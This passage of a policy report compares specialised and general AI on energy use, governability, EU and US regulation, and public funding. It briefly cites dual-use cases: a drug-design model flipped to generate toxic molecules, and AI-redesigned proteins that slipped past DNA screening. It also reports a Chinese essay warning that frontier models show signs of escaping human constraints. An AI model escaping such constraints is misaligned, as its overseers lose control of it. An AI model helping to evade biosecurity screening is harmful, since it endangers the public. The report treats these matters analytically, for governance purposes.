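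Total energy use has still risen. The energy industry site Enlit reports the IEA's finding that energy per AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet demand from AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. Together, those figures would mean that people did about 15 times as much with AI as the year before.

A rebound effect occurs when a cheaper service leads people to use more of it, which cancels some or all of the saving. Some of the growth in AI is surely a rebound, but companies also released better products that people would have wanted at the old prices. The effect should be weaker for specialised systems. Demand for a crop-disease service is limited by the number of sick plants farmers have, whereas people keep finding new uses for a general model.

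Each of those new uses also takes more energy. Bahi's central estimates are 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer, 4.7 Wh for an answer with long reasoning and 150 Wh for one coding-agent task. If a billion people each asked for 20 short answers and ten agent tasks a day, their requests would use about as much electricity as all the world's data centres in 2026. The evidence for the agent figure is weak, since it comes from one analyst's own usage records and partly from guesses about how much energy a model needs to reread its earlier work. But the new uses very likely do take more energy, and IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) also attributes the projected growth to new kinds of use.

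AI might save more energy elsewhere than it consumes. To offset 175 TWh, it would have to cut the world's other electricity use by about 0.6%, which may be possible. *The global diffusion of artificial intelligence exposes an efficiency–transformation gap* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 69 countries from 2000 to 2023 and finds that the spread of AI was associated with lower energy use per unit of economic output. However, it finds no robust progress on climate action, and some signs that building digital infrastructure temporarily crowded out green innovation.

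That evidence mostly predates large language models, and a study of this type can't fully separate AI's effects from those of other changes that happen as countries get richer. The savings it discusses come from jobs that suit specialised systems, such as forecasting electricity demand and running factories more efficiently. A funder should credit those savings to the systems that produce them, not to AI in general.

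### Whether energy rules out superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, argued that nobody could power a superintelligence built from present-day chips. They estimated the power it would need as

P = B × f × G × s.

B is the power a human brain uses, 12 watts, and f is how many times less efficient computers are than brains. G is the number of people the system must match as a group, and s is how far it must surpass them.

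They took f from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse's brain in great biological detail. A human brain simulated in the same way would need 2.7 gigawatts and run about 30,000 times slower than a real one. After correcting for speed, they set f at 2.7 × 10¹³. Their numbers imply about a quarter of that, but the difference matters little here. With G at eight billion and s at 3, the power required is 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts. Surpassing one person would take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

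By the same formula, just matching one person's intelligence would take 3.2 × 10¹⁴ watts, nearly 6,000 times the average power of all the world's data centres in 2025. General models running on a fraction of that power have since produced research mathematics and beaten human experts at choosing AI experiments. Stiefel and Coggan could reply that they had already said success in limited domains doesn't prove human-level intelligence, but that reply gets weaker as models succeed in more domains.

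The paper's mistake was to measure the energy needed to simulate brain cells instead of the energy needed to do the work. The paper observes that a car and an ox need the same energy to pull a cart, but a car doesn't have to simulate the ox's muscles. If a coding agent uses 150 Wh on a task that would take a programmer three hours, it uses about four times as much energy as the programmer's brain would. Even if that estimate were off by a factor of a thousand, the ratio would be nowhere near 27 trillion.

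This calculation gives little reason to expect that superintelligence will need more power than anyone can supply, though it could. Electricity constraints are more likely to delay it than to prevent it. The IEA lists gas turbines, transformers and grid connections among the bottlenecks for new data centres, and some of them take years to clear.

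## Which kind of AI is easier to govern

Supporters of task-specific AI usually count ease of control among its advantages. An official could test that claim by asking five questions about any system:

1. Can a law name its purpose?
2. Can tests cover the ways people will use it?
3. Can anyone monitor that use?
4. Can a regulator withdraw permission?
5. Is someone responsible when it causes harm?

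One task-specific system is usually easier to govern than one general-purpose agent, mainly because its purpose is easier to define and it is easier to test. But some narrow systems are still dangerous, and a government has to supervise thousands of task-specific systems at once.

### A device that screens for eye disease

IDx-DR is software that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let clinics act on its results without a doctor interpreting the image, the first time it had allowed this for any device.

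The FDA's authorisation defines the software's purpose precisely. It covers adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and the clinic must use a particular camera. The software tells the patient either to see an eye specialist or to come back in 12 months. Because there are only two results, a trial can measure how often the software misses patients who need a specialist and how often it refers patients who don't. According to the FDA's announcement, the trial covered 900 patients at ten primary care sites, and the software correctly classified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of the rest.

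The FDA reserves its strictest review, premarket approval, for the riskiest devices. Most AI devices go through an easier procedure called 510(k), in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. So when a salesperson tells a hospital that a product has "FDA approval", the hospital should ask which procedure the company used and what evidence it supplied.

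A fixed purpose also makes updates manageable. A company can ask the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes to the software and how the company will test each one. It can then run the old and new versions on the same photographs and compare the results. The supplier of a general model would struggle to write such a plan, because it doesn't know most of the jobs an update might affect.

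Monitoring is the weak point. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that they learn about, but a patient whose disease the software missed may not find out for years. Doctors may also use a device on patients outside the authorised group, in which case the doctors take on some of the responsibility.

### Waymo's freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where driverless cars may operate. When it gave Waymo a deployment permit, the DMV explained that such a permit lets a company offer its technology commercially, whereas a testing permit limits what it can charge (California DMV, 2021). According to *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026), a company now tests its cars with a safety driver and then without one, and ordinary cars must cover 50,000 miles in each stage.

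Fifty thousand miles is much too short a distance to show that a car is safe. A car as safe as the human drivers in Waymo's comparison would have an 83% chance of finishing it without an injury crash, and a car five times as dangerous would still have a 39% chance. The requirement can stop a very dangerous car, but the DMV needs data from real service to judge a mediocre one.

The DMV used such evidence in November 2026. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into an active freeway construction closure near Burlingame, and that another appeared to try to get around a police traffic break. The DMV found an "imminent hazard" and barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, starting November 11, until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

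City service continued because the DMV could restrict one kind of road without deciding whether driverless cars are safe in general. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) notes that the order changed both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, so Waymo can't continue on freeways by classifying the trips as tests. The company then stopped using freeways everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, as Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

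California can also monitor and direct the cars while they are on the road. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* says that emergency officials can send a company an electronic request to have its cars leave or avoid an area, and the cars must do so within two minutes. Responsibility is also fairly clear, since Waymo develops the software, runs the service and holds the permit.

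The case is less encouraging about testing. Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in May and did so again in November, even after the DMV had imposed restrictions and corrective measures. The company's excellent average record was little help in predicting these failures, because an unusual road closure barely affects an average over 271 million miles.

### A general-purpose agent

An agent such as GPT-6 Astra has no comparable purpose that a law could specify, because it does what its user asks, such as booking a flight or examining a company's accounts.

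Tests can cover only a sample of those uses. If an agent can use 20 programs and a job takes five steps, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of programs, before counting what the agent types into each one. Evaluators can check for particular dangerous skills, such as breaking into computers, but a welfare office learns very little from those checks about how well the agent will assess claims.

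An AI agent can be easier to monitor than a medical device, because a company that runs the agent on its own servers can record every request. But if a service received a billion messages a day and its filter wrongly flagged one in a thousand, reviewers would face a million false alarms every day. The company can also switch the agent off for everyone. Once people have downloaded an open model, however, nobody can reliably monitor or recall it.

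Responsibility is often unclear, because one company may train the model, another may build a product on it, and a customer may give that product access to its own files. A lawsuit may settle part of this. The Los Angeles Times reported in November 2026 that California is suing OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). OpenAI's agents were under evaluation at the time, so a law that applied only to products on sale would not have covered them.

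| Question | Eye-screening device | Waymo's cars | General-purpose agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a law name the purpose? | Yes, one diagnosis | Yes, driving on permitted roads | No |
| Can tests cover the uses? | Mostly | Common conditions, but few rare ones | Only a sample |
| Can anyone monitor use? | Partly; missed cases may stay hidden | Yes | Yes on the company's servers, no for downloaded models |
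| Can a regulator withdraw permission? | Yes | Yes, one type of road at a time | Yes for hosted models, hardly at all for downloaded ones |
| Is someone responsible? | The maker, or a doctor who goes beyond the authorised use | Waymo | Often disputed |

How easy a model is to govern depends largely on how people use it. For example, a hospital that uses a general model only to draft radiology reports can test it on old scans.

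### Europe's two sets of rules

The European Union regulates both kinds of AI. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates AI systems based on their risks and general-purpose models based on their capabilities.

The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses, including scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who can borrow money, and controlling safety equipment in transport. Companies that supply AI for these uses, whether narrow or general, will have to manage its risks, use suitable data, keep detailed records and allow for human oversight.

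The main test for models is how much computation was used to train them. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, summarize their training data and have a copyright policy. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm across the EU. Its developer must also evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

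The EU changed its timetable in July 2026 with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. These dates now apply:

| Rules | In force from |
|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | February 2, 2025 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, exams and credit | December 2, 2027 |
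| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The Commission can already fine the developer of a frontier model, but the main rules for a program that sorts job applications are still a year away. This order suggests that narrow systems are not always easier to govern.

Part of the reason is that detailed rules need detailed standards. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first harmonised standard for AI providers only in October 2026. National authorities were also late to set up the organisations that will assess products, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the law demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes mostly delayed the problem. If that is right, the same problems will return in 2027.

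The delay also exempts some products. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amending law, shows that high-risk systems on the market by the new dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A company could launch a program for sorting job applications in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years. But systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

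The Commission could move faster on general models because it deals with few companies and leaves them more discretion. It hasn't requested any standards for these models and points developers to a voluntary code of practice instead. The code asks each company to write its own safety framework and follow it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that, under the code, a developer must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks that the work is effective. This is a good way to assign responsibility, but it can't show that a model is fit for any particular job.

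The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Commission can make a company's promises legally binding, much as it does in competition cases. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 people when these powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

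The Digital Omnibus also makes the AI Office the only supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own general model. This should help with supervising an agent that one company both trains and sells. A smaller company that adapts someone else's general system for a high-risk use takes on the legal duties. The original supplier normally has to hand over documents and technical access, but it can avoid this by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A hospital or school should therefore check that the company selling it the adapted system can get the information it needs from the original supplier.

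### Access before release in the United States

The United States has no equivalent law for general models, but its government has delayed and restricted some of them. Lawfare described the arrangements in October 2026 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement.

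On June 12, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's article calls this a licensing system in practice.

The Anthropic case shows that a government can withdraw permission for a general model very quickly when one company runs it, because officials don't have to find thousands of copies in clinics. But a company can't easily comply with a test it hasn't seen, and in November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its AI testing framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Without published criteria, outsiders also can't tell whether officials are treating competitors equally.

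Thirty days may be enough for the government to examine a model for known dangers, such as help with cyberattacks. The FDA, by contrast, checks whether a product works for a stated purpose. A model could pass the thirty-day examination and still be useless for diagnosing eye disease.

A check before release also misses what a company does with a model internally, and developers use their newest models for their own research before anyone else can buy them. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the European law may still cover models that are never released to the public.

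### Narrow systems that can do great harm

A narrow system can be easy to understand and still be very dangerous. Aguirre, who wants governments to encourage Tool AI, accepts this in Keep The Future Human. Today, a person who wants a chemical weapon has to pay a team of chemists and persuade them to break the law, but a sufficiently capable tool could replace the team.

Specialised models have already shown part of the danger. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) describes an experiment by Urbina and colleagues with a model their company used to design medicines. The model was normally set to avoid toxic molecules. When they reversed that setting, it generated 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. They did not synthesise any of the molecules, and making and delivering such a weapon would still have been difficult.

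Biological design tools raise a similar problem. Companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous organism or toxin. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann et al., 2025) found that AI could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening software missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. In this case, the DNA manufacturer was the best place to intervene because it can block an order whichever model the customer used.

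European AI law probably wouldn't cover such a tool. It exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, and under the Commission's guidelines a model is general-purpose only if it can generate language, or images or video from text. A government that concentrated on general AI could miss a dangerous model because the model works with proteins instead of language.

With surveillance, better performance can increase the harm. A face recognition program has a clear purpose and an obvious test, but a government that wants to track its critics benefits from high accuracy. The EU therefore bans some uses however well the system works. Companies may not collect faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases and, with some exceptions, police may not use live video to identify people in public places.

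Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each attack, are also narrow. An army can define a weapon's purpose in a sentence and test the weapon on a firing range. Monitoring it is much harder in a war, where the enemy may jam communications. After a mistaken attack, an investigator may struggle to decide whether the commander, the manufacturer or the programmer was responsible. European AI law exempts military systems altogether.

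### Thousands of products, one regulator

Even harmless products take up a regulator's time. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled medical devices passed 1,200 in 2025. If checking each device took an official two weeks a year, the FDA would need about 52 full-time staff for the job, more than work in the EU's whole unit for evaluating general models. Countries would need similar teams for AI in cars, schools, banks and welfare offices, although many of these fields already have regulators who know them well.

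General models could reduce some of this work. If 500 products use the same model, one team can look for dangerous abilities in the model and share its findings, while specialists test the products. But the products would also share the model's faults, and a bad update could affect all 500 on the same day. A regulator would have more work supervising 500 unrelated systems, but those systems would be less likely to fail at the same time.

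### Whether a line around AGI could be enforced

A law that closed Aguirre's "gates" to AGI would need a boundary that inspectors could check. Companies would have a strong incentive to stay just on the permitted side of it.

The easiest way would be to relabel the product. A company could sell a general agent as a "legal assistant" even though the agent could also write software and run a business. The EU's product rules are vulnerable to a version of this, because the supplier decides whether preventing danger is part of a system's intended purpose. But a system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component whatever the supplier calls it.

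The EU's new ban on AI that makes sexual images without consent is a better template for regulating general systems. It covers products intended for that purpose and those that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images and lack adequate protections. A law about AGI could similarly apply to a system based on its capabilities and safeguards, regardless of what its developer calls it. Inspectors would still need tests for generality and autonomy that developers couldn't easily manipulate, and nobody has agreed on those.

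A company could also assemble a general system from parts. Aguirre favours such systems if people can follow what the parts do, but a less careful developer could use the same approach to avoid a limit. Ten models trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations each would all fall below the European threshold for systemic risk, though their training would total 9 × 10²⁵. The inspector would have to examine the finished system as well as the individual models.

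The rules for modified models leave another gap. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies a model becomes legally responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, another company could add almost 2 × 10²⁵ without becoming a provider. A new model trained with that much computation would be well above the threshold for systemic risk. The exemption protects the many small firms that fine-tune models, but it also covers very large modifications by anyone with enough computing power to make them.

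Thresholds for computing power also go out of date. As companies use more computing power, more models exceed the threshold without being unusual. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the European threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would soon exceed it, but the Commission hadn't committed to changing it.

Better methods cause the opposite problem. If the computation needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train in late 2023 would take about 5 × 10²² in late 2026. That is below even the lower figure that the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. The estimate is very uncertain, but a fixed threshold will eventually exclude models with the abilities that worried regulators. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities, but only if someone has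 tested the model and found them.

Rules for frontier AI are much more practical to enforce. To finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a company would need around 32,000 H100 chips, which would draw 22 megawatts, excluding cooling and other equipment. Few companies can buy that many chips, and a site that uses so much electricity is hard to hide from the grid operator. Inspectors could visit every such site in the world more easily than every hospital that uses AI.

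This advantage weakens over time for any given level of ability. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, training the same model would take about 5,300 chips after one year and 900 after two, and by then many more companies and universities could train it. Spreading the training across several buildings would make it even harder to find. A limit on computing power could therefore delay wide access to a dangerous ability by perhaps a few years.

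## What governments fund, and how far public money can steer AI

Governments influence AI through funding as well as regulation. The biggest public programmes mostly support practical uses in industry, health and science, or data centres that can run any kind of AI. Companies and private investors pay for most of the work towards AGI.

### China's "AI Plus" initiative

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, adopted a plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The plan, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), sets a target of more than 70% adoption for smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030.

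韩 (2026), in *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案*, reports that the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, will give priority to using AI for dangerous, dirty and tiring work such as mining, work at heights and disaster rescue. The agency wants practical uses to drive technical innovation.

China has more than 30 national pilot bases that help companies try out AI in real industrial settings, according to Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026). China's National Development and Reform Commission puts AI's "penetration rate" in key industries above 80%, but that figure doesn't show how much of the work AI does in each industry.

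The plan also supports general models, promising research on new model designs, more efficient training and very large computing clusters. A later manufacturing plan, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, aims to put three to five general-purpose models to deep use in factories and to create specialised models for every industrial sector.

AI Plus has targets but no overall budget, so the money comes through other channels. *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* (Ma and Tan, 2025) describes a national fund of 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) for AI infrastructure and advanced technology. The fund can invest in anything from computing and data to robots and driverless cars. A separate venture capital fund of 100 billion yuan covers AI along with quantum technology, medicines and other priorities.

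Data centres involve much larger sums. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reports that Chinese officials are drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years, with state telecoms companies running most of the sites. But Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had projected the same total in January 2025. The data centres could serve either AGI or task-specific AI.

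### Europe's strategy and its gigafactories

The EU's main programme for practical uses of AI, the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), is smaller. It commits around €1 billion from existing programmes to help hospitals, factories, public offices and other users adopt AI. When the Commission published the strategy, only 13.5% of EU businesses used AI. The strategy's projects include screening centres for cancer and heart disease, and support for moving AI-powered robots from laboratories into workplaces.

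The strategy also goes beyond task-specific AI. The Commission writes that current advances are leading towards AGI, and it wants Europe to have its own frontier models. It plans competitions to develop open frontier models, with free time on European supercomputers for selected projects.

The EU also plans up to seven AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres with a combined headline cost of €30 billion. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, the EU and national governments are expected to provide up to €10 billion and private investors €20 billion.

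Most of the public share is still uncertain. According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), the only firm EU commitment is about €1 billion, which member states should match. Together, that is roughly €2 billion, or 7% of the headline figure. The rest depends on an EU budget starting in 2028 that governments haven't yet agreed on. In November, the organisers moved one of the two bidding deadlines to February 4, 2027, to give governments time to finish their own budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

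Under the scheme in EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), governments will put money into the buildings and also act as an "anchor customer", promising to buy computing time so that private investors face less risk. Researchers, public bodies and companies will then use that time to train or run models.

Even the smaller sites must have at least 75,000 advanced chips. If those chips were only as fast as NVIDIA's H100, one site could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in under six weeks. The same chips could instead be used for weather models and protein folding during that time.

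### The Genesis Mission

The largest recent American programme for civilian AI is the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science. President Trump launched it in November 2025 with an executive order that put the Department of Energy (DOE) in charge. The department is building a platform that connects researchers with data, computing power and AI tools. The mission aims to double the productivity and impact of American research spending within a decade (insideHPC, *DOE Awards $320M for Genesis Mission, AI for Science*, 2025).

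According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), more than 15 agencies will contribute research awards, datasets and facilities. Not all of the $5 billion is extra money. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, reports that most of the DOE's early commitments, $320 million in awards and a further $294 million on offer, came from its regular annual budget.

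That regular budget may also shrink. The DOE Office of Science requested $7.14 billion for 2027, $1.1 billion (13%) less than in 2026, while making AI a primary focus. If Congress agreed, Genesis would partly move money from other science into AI. The department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, said at an event that the mission needs "a lot more" funding (FedScoop, 2026).

Genesis will pay for specialised scientific models and for general infrastructure. The Department of Energy also counts its purchases of commercial AI tools in its AI budget, so some of that budget goes to companies that already sell general models.

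### India and Africa

In March 2024, India's cabinet approved 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years for the IndiaAI Mission. About 44% was for computing power, mainly to subsidise time on chips that private companies own. Another 19% was for a centre to develop Indian models, including large general ones, and a similar share was for financing start-ups. Applications in fields such as farming and health got less than 7%, and a platform for sharing datasets got 2%.

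This is mainly an infrastructure programme. Subsidised computing helps a team building a crop-disease model as much as one building a chatbot, but neither can do much without good data. Two per cent for data looks low, given how much AlphaFold and the weather models relied on public records.

At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments endorsed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund for infrastructure, companies, skills and research. That sum was a target for combined public, private and philanthropic contributions, and the governments do not yet have the money.

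Smaller budgets make the choice of what to build at home more important. Benjamin Rosman, who chairs the advisory panel for South Africa's AI policy, told officials visiting Silicon Valley in November that the country doesn't need to build everything itself. SAnews' *SA urged to build capacity to harness AI opportunities* (2026) reports that he advised them to decide which abilities to develop locally, where to find foreign partners, and where depending on others would be too dangerous. A country could reasonably rent a general model to draft letters but have its own experts test the software that decides who gets a pension.

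### Whether China favours applications and America favours AGI

The Chinese government's stated priorities mostly favor useful applications of AI, although Beijing also pays for general models and the computing they need. The common claim that the United States wants AGI instead confuses the government with American companies. President Trump talks about winning the race to superintelligence, but the Genesis Mission pays for energy, materials and other scientific research.

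Some Chinese companies are also openly trying to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that the company would pursue AGI and keep releasing open models. Fan and Li (2026) report in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that the company's managers put advanced research ahead of quick revenue.

The Chinese state has a small stake in that work. DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion in its first funding round in June 2026. The national AI fund had hoped to lead the round but contributed only $150 million (2% of the total), a tenth of what the technology company Tencent put in, according to TechCentral.ie. DeepSeek's founder, Liang, supplied about 20 billion yuan, nearly half the total, which the South China Morning Post expects will keep him in charge of the company's direction.

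Other investors got no voting rights and can't sell for five years. Emirates 24/7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure* reports that the state fund was the only exception. The fund may therefore have more influence than 2% would normally give it. Still, the government didn't set DeepSeek's goal, and counting all $7.4 billion as Chinese policy would be misleading.

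Chinese officials are also paying more attention to the dangers of the most advanced AI. The NDRC said on November 3 that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering AI systems' whole life cycle, according to the news site ifeng. The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in a Chinese outlet this authoritative.

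An essay is weaker evidence of a government's priorities than a law or a budget, but this one casts doubt on the idea that China sees AI only as a tool for factories. A government can fund applications first and still want to regulate frontier models first, which is close to what advocates of tool AI recommend.

### Public money beside private money

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $2.3 billion a day on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026. The last column of the table shows how long they would take to spend each public sum at that rate.

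| Programme | Money | What it mainly supports | Equivalent company spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's national AI fund | $8.2 billion | General and specialised AI, and infrastructure | 3.6 days |
| EU Apply AI strategy | About €1 billion | Particular uses, with some frontier research | 12 hours |
| EU gigafactories, public share | Up to €10 billion, mostly not yet firm | Infrastructure for both kinds of AI | 5 days |
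| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion | Scientific uses and shared infrastructure | 2 days |
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.25 billion over five years | Infrastructure, Indian models and start-ups | 13 hours |
| Proposed Africa AI Fund | $60 billion target, partly private | Infrastructure, companies and skills | 26 days |

China's planned spending on data centres is unusually large, at about $60 billion a year. Trivium China calls even that "peanuts" compared with the $760 billion it expects the largest American cloud companies to spend in 2026. Chinese companies don't make up the difference, since American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres in 2025 as they did, according to an estimate cited by BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank.

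None of these governments could outspend the leading companies. A billion euros would barely affect frontier models, but it could make up most of the total spending on a crop or a disease that companies ignore.

### Neglected uses

The Center for Global Development argues that general models will probably become able to do most digital work, but that companies won't develop them equally well for every field. Computing power, energy and data are scarce, so companies will start with the most profitable customers, and smallholder farmers will probably have to wait. The center's researcher admits this might be wrong if AI could collect farm data remotely or produce good artificial data, because serving farmers would then cost much less.

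Language is another gap. UNDP's *Seeing Around the Bend* (2026) reports that AI works well in fewer than 100 of the world's 7,000-plus languages. Companies have a commercial reason to add a language with 50 million speakers, but almost none to add one with 50,000. A funder that wants to add to what the market does should therefore start with languages that have few speakers.

The main risk of funding a task-specific system is that a general model soon does the same job, as happened with AI tutors. Suppose a crop-disease system costs $3 million, takes two years to build, and then gives farmers benefits worth $2 million a year until a general model can replace it. It needs 18 months of use to repay its cost, so it is worth building only if general models take at least three and a half years to catch up. If the team could launch in six months, two years would be enough.

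Funders can't know that date, partly because AI companies don't publish their plans. But funders can avoid long projects, pay in stages, and stop funding a project when a general model passes the same test. They can also spend more on data and tests, which outlast any one model. In some districts, a truck that delivers medicine would do more good than either kind of AI.

### Buying results and opening data

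A government can also leave the choice of technology to suppliers. A farm ministry could promise to pay for every correct diagnosis from any system that passes its trial, whether specialised or general. If a general model then overtook a specialised one, the specialised system's supplier would bear most of the loss and the ministry would switch. Small countries can use this method too. UNDP found public purchasing was a practical way to steer AI adoption in Trinidad and Tobago.

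This works only if officials can write a good test and the supplier can afford to wait for payment. A small local company may need some money upfront, which puts part of the risk back on the ministry.

Opening up data can attract developers who would never apply for a grant. In its AI Plus plan, China promises to release content from publicly funded projects, as far as copyright law allows. The European Commission wants manufacturers to pool their data through trusted third parties, because one factory may have too few examples of a rare fault to train a model on.

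Developers of general models can use open data too, so it doesn't favour specialised systems for long. That matters to a funder who wants to slow AGI development, but not to one who only wants farmers to get better advice.

### A prize that worked

In 2004 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 140 miles of the Mojave Desert. The best entry got stuck after about seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and in October 2005 held another race, in which five vehicles finished a 132-mile course. Sebastian Thrun, who led the winning team from Stanford, later started the Google project that became Waymo.

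The $2 million prize was tiny compared with what companies have since spent on driverless cars, and the teams and DARPA spent far more than that on the races. Driverless cars also took many more years to progress from empty desert to city streets. But the race showed that the task was possible and brought together people who went on to build an industry. DARPA didn't have to guess which design would win, because the race produced a clear result.

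Prizes suit tasks whose results are easy to recognise. The European Commission plans one for drugs against hard-to-cure diseases such as Alzheimer's. The winner would get computing time and advice on bringing the discovery to market. That contest will be harder to judge, because a promising molecule can still fail in patients years later.

### Conditions on computing power

Governments that supply computing power can ask for something in return. The EU's planned competitions offer free supercomputer time for frontier models that will be open to public bodies, scientists and businesses. A government could also reserve time for medical research, or require users to share their test results.

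Conditions on publicly funded computing influence only those who need it. A university may accept them, but a company that can buy 100,000 chips will not. The conditions can therefore help neglected projects but do little to restrain the companies closest to AGI.

### When everyone follows the same signal

Public money can steer too many investors at once, as it has in China. State-owned capital supplied 82% of new contributions to Chinese venture funds in 2024. Wang explains in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that when Beijing names a priority, local governments change what their funds support, and private investors and founders follow.

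The national funds are supposed to have horizons of 15 to 20 years, but they pass money to regional funds and private managers who want results much sooner. Local officials change posts every three to five years and need results to show before they leave. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals also let investors demand their money back if the company misses a target.

Data centres were one of the disappointments. The Chinese government wanted to move heavy computing to western provinces, where electricity is cheaper. Developers proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, many of them outside those provinces. Many centres have since stood idle or run at 20–30% of capacity, and developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. The NDRC has responded by tightening approval rules and telling local governments not to duplicate one another's investments.

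Much the same happened with language models. By mid-2023 China had at least 130, many of them nearly identical, and Robin Li, the head of the technology company Baidu, called the contest a significant waste of computing power. Investors lost money on many of the companies, but the competition also cut the price of using Chinese models by more than 90%, making AI far cheaper for users such as factories and clinics.

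## How priorities could be set internationally

When Chinese funders all followed the same signal from Beijing, the country ended up with idle data centres and dozens of near-identical language models. Governments that wanted to coordinate better would need an agreed way to compare very different projects, such as a tool for diagnosing crop disease and a system for monitoring progress towards AGI. Health researchers have used such a method for almost two decades, and AI experts have run a few similar exercises. The UN now has two bodies that could help with a larger exercise, though neither can make rules.

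### Ranking projects step by step

If 20 governments put $100 million into a joint fund for AI, they would first have to agree on what the money is for, who should benefit and by when. A two-year programme for farmers and a 30-year programme to prevent catastrophes would require very different choices. The governments would then list possible projects and the criteria for judging them, such as cost or the number of people helped. The projects should be similarly specific, because nobody can sensibly compare "AI for health" with a $2 million trial of a tuberculosis test.

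Staff would next gather evidence on what each project would cost, how well similar ones have worked and who is already paying for them. Experts would use this evidence to score every project on every criterion. They should score the projects separately before they meet, so that they don't copy the most senior person.

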